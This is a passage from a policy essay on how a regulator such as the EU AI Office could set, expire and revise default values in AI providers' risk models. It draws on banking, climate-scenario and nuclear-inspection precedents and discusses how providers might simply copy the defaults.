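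**5. The AI Office revises the defaults when stated events occur.** The triggers might include an AI model that solves every task in a benchmark, a new kind of attack, a count of real attacks outside the published range, and accepted evidence from several providers that the same default is wrong. The climate case is a reason to add the correction or retraction of an important source. The AI Office should decide in advance what providers do until a default is revised, such as going back to the previous value or reporting results for both ends of a wider range. The new supplier scenario would go into the next edition, so that every other provider would have to consider it.

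When the defaults change, providers should recalculate their last results with the new values, so that nobody mistakes a change in method for a change in risk. The NGFS did something similar in 2024, when it published damage estimates for the old and new functions under both the old and new assumptions.

The AI Office could also add a floor, like the output floor in banking, to limit the total effect of many small departures from the reference model that each look reasonable.

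### How the procedure could fail

A provider might do no more than copy the defaults. Suppose a thorough search for new scenarios costs €1 million and has a 30% chance of finding one that requires €20 million of extra safeguards. Searching costs the provider an expected €7 million, while copying the defaults costs almost nothing and looks compliant. If most providers copied the defaults, they would not examine the risks specific to their own products, and the AI Office would stop learning about scenarios it had missed. They would again be relying on a single risk model, even though each had submitted its own.

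The AI Office could pay independent evaluators to search each product for scenarios outside the common list, and treat a serious scenario that they found easily and the provider had not reported as evidence of poor risk assessment. This would probably be more effective than asking every provider to explain how it had looked for such scenarios and publishing the number each had found, because a provider can easily invent a few trivial ones.

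The reviews also depend on access. Reviewers who can't see the records of blocked accounts can't reliably judge whether there would be 240 attempts or 300. If they simply accept the provider's figure, the outcome depends on the provider's own risk model whenever the two models differ. A provider gets no credit for better safeguards if reviewers always insist on the default. In both cases the second risk model adds little except paperwork. The NRC can settle a dispute about a portable pump because its inspectors can examine it. The AI Office would need similar access to logs, internal tests and versions of the AI model without safeguards, or evaluators inside the company with that access.

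Slow updates would do more damage in AI than they have in climate scenarios. If the harm that the best AI models could add doubled every six months, 18-month-old defaults would understate it by a factor of eight. A provider with an up-to-date risk model would then report a higher figure than a competitor that used the defaults, and might wonder why it should accept stricter safeguards.

The AI Office could give each default an expiry date, after which providers would have to use the high end of its range. If the default number of attempts was 300, with a range of 150 to 900, providers would have to use 900 once it expired, tripling the estimate. This would give them a strong reason to supply evidence for an update instead of waiting for one. As with the bank stress tests, the regulator itself would still have to look for errors that favour providers.
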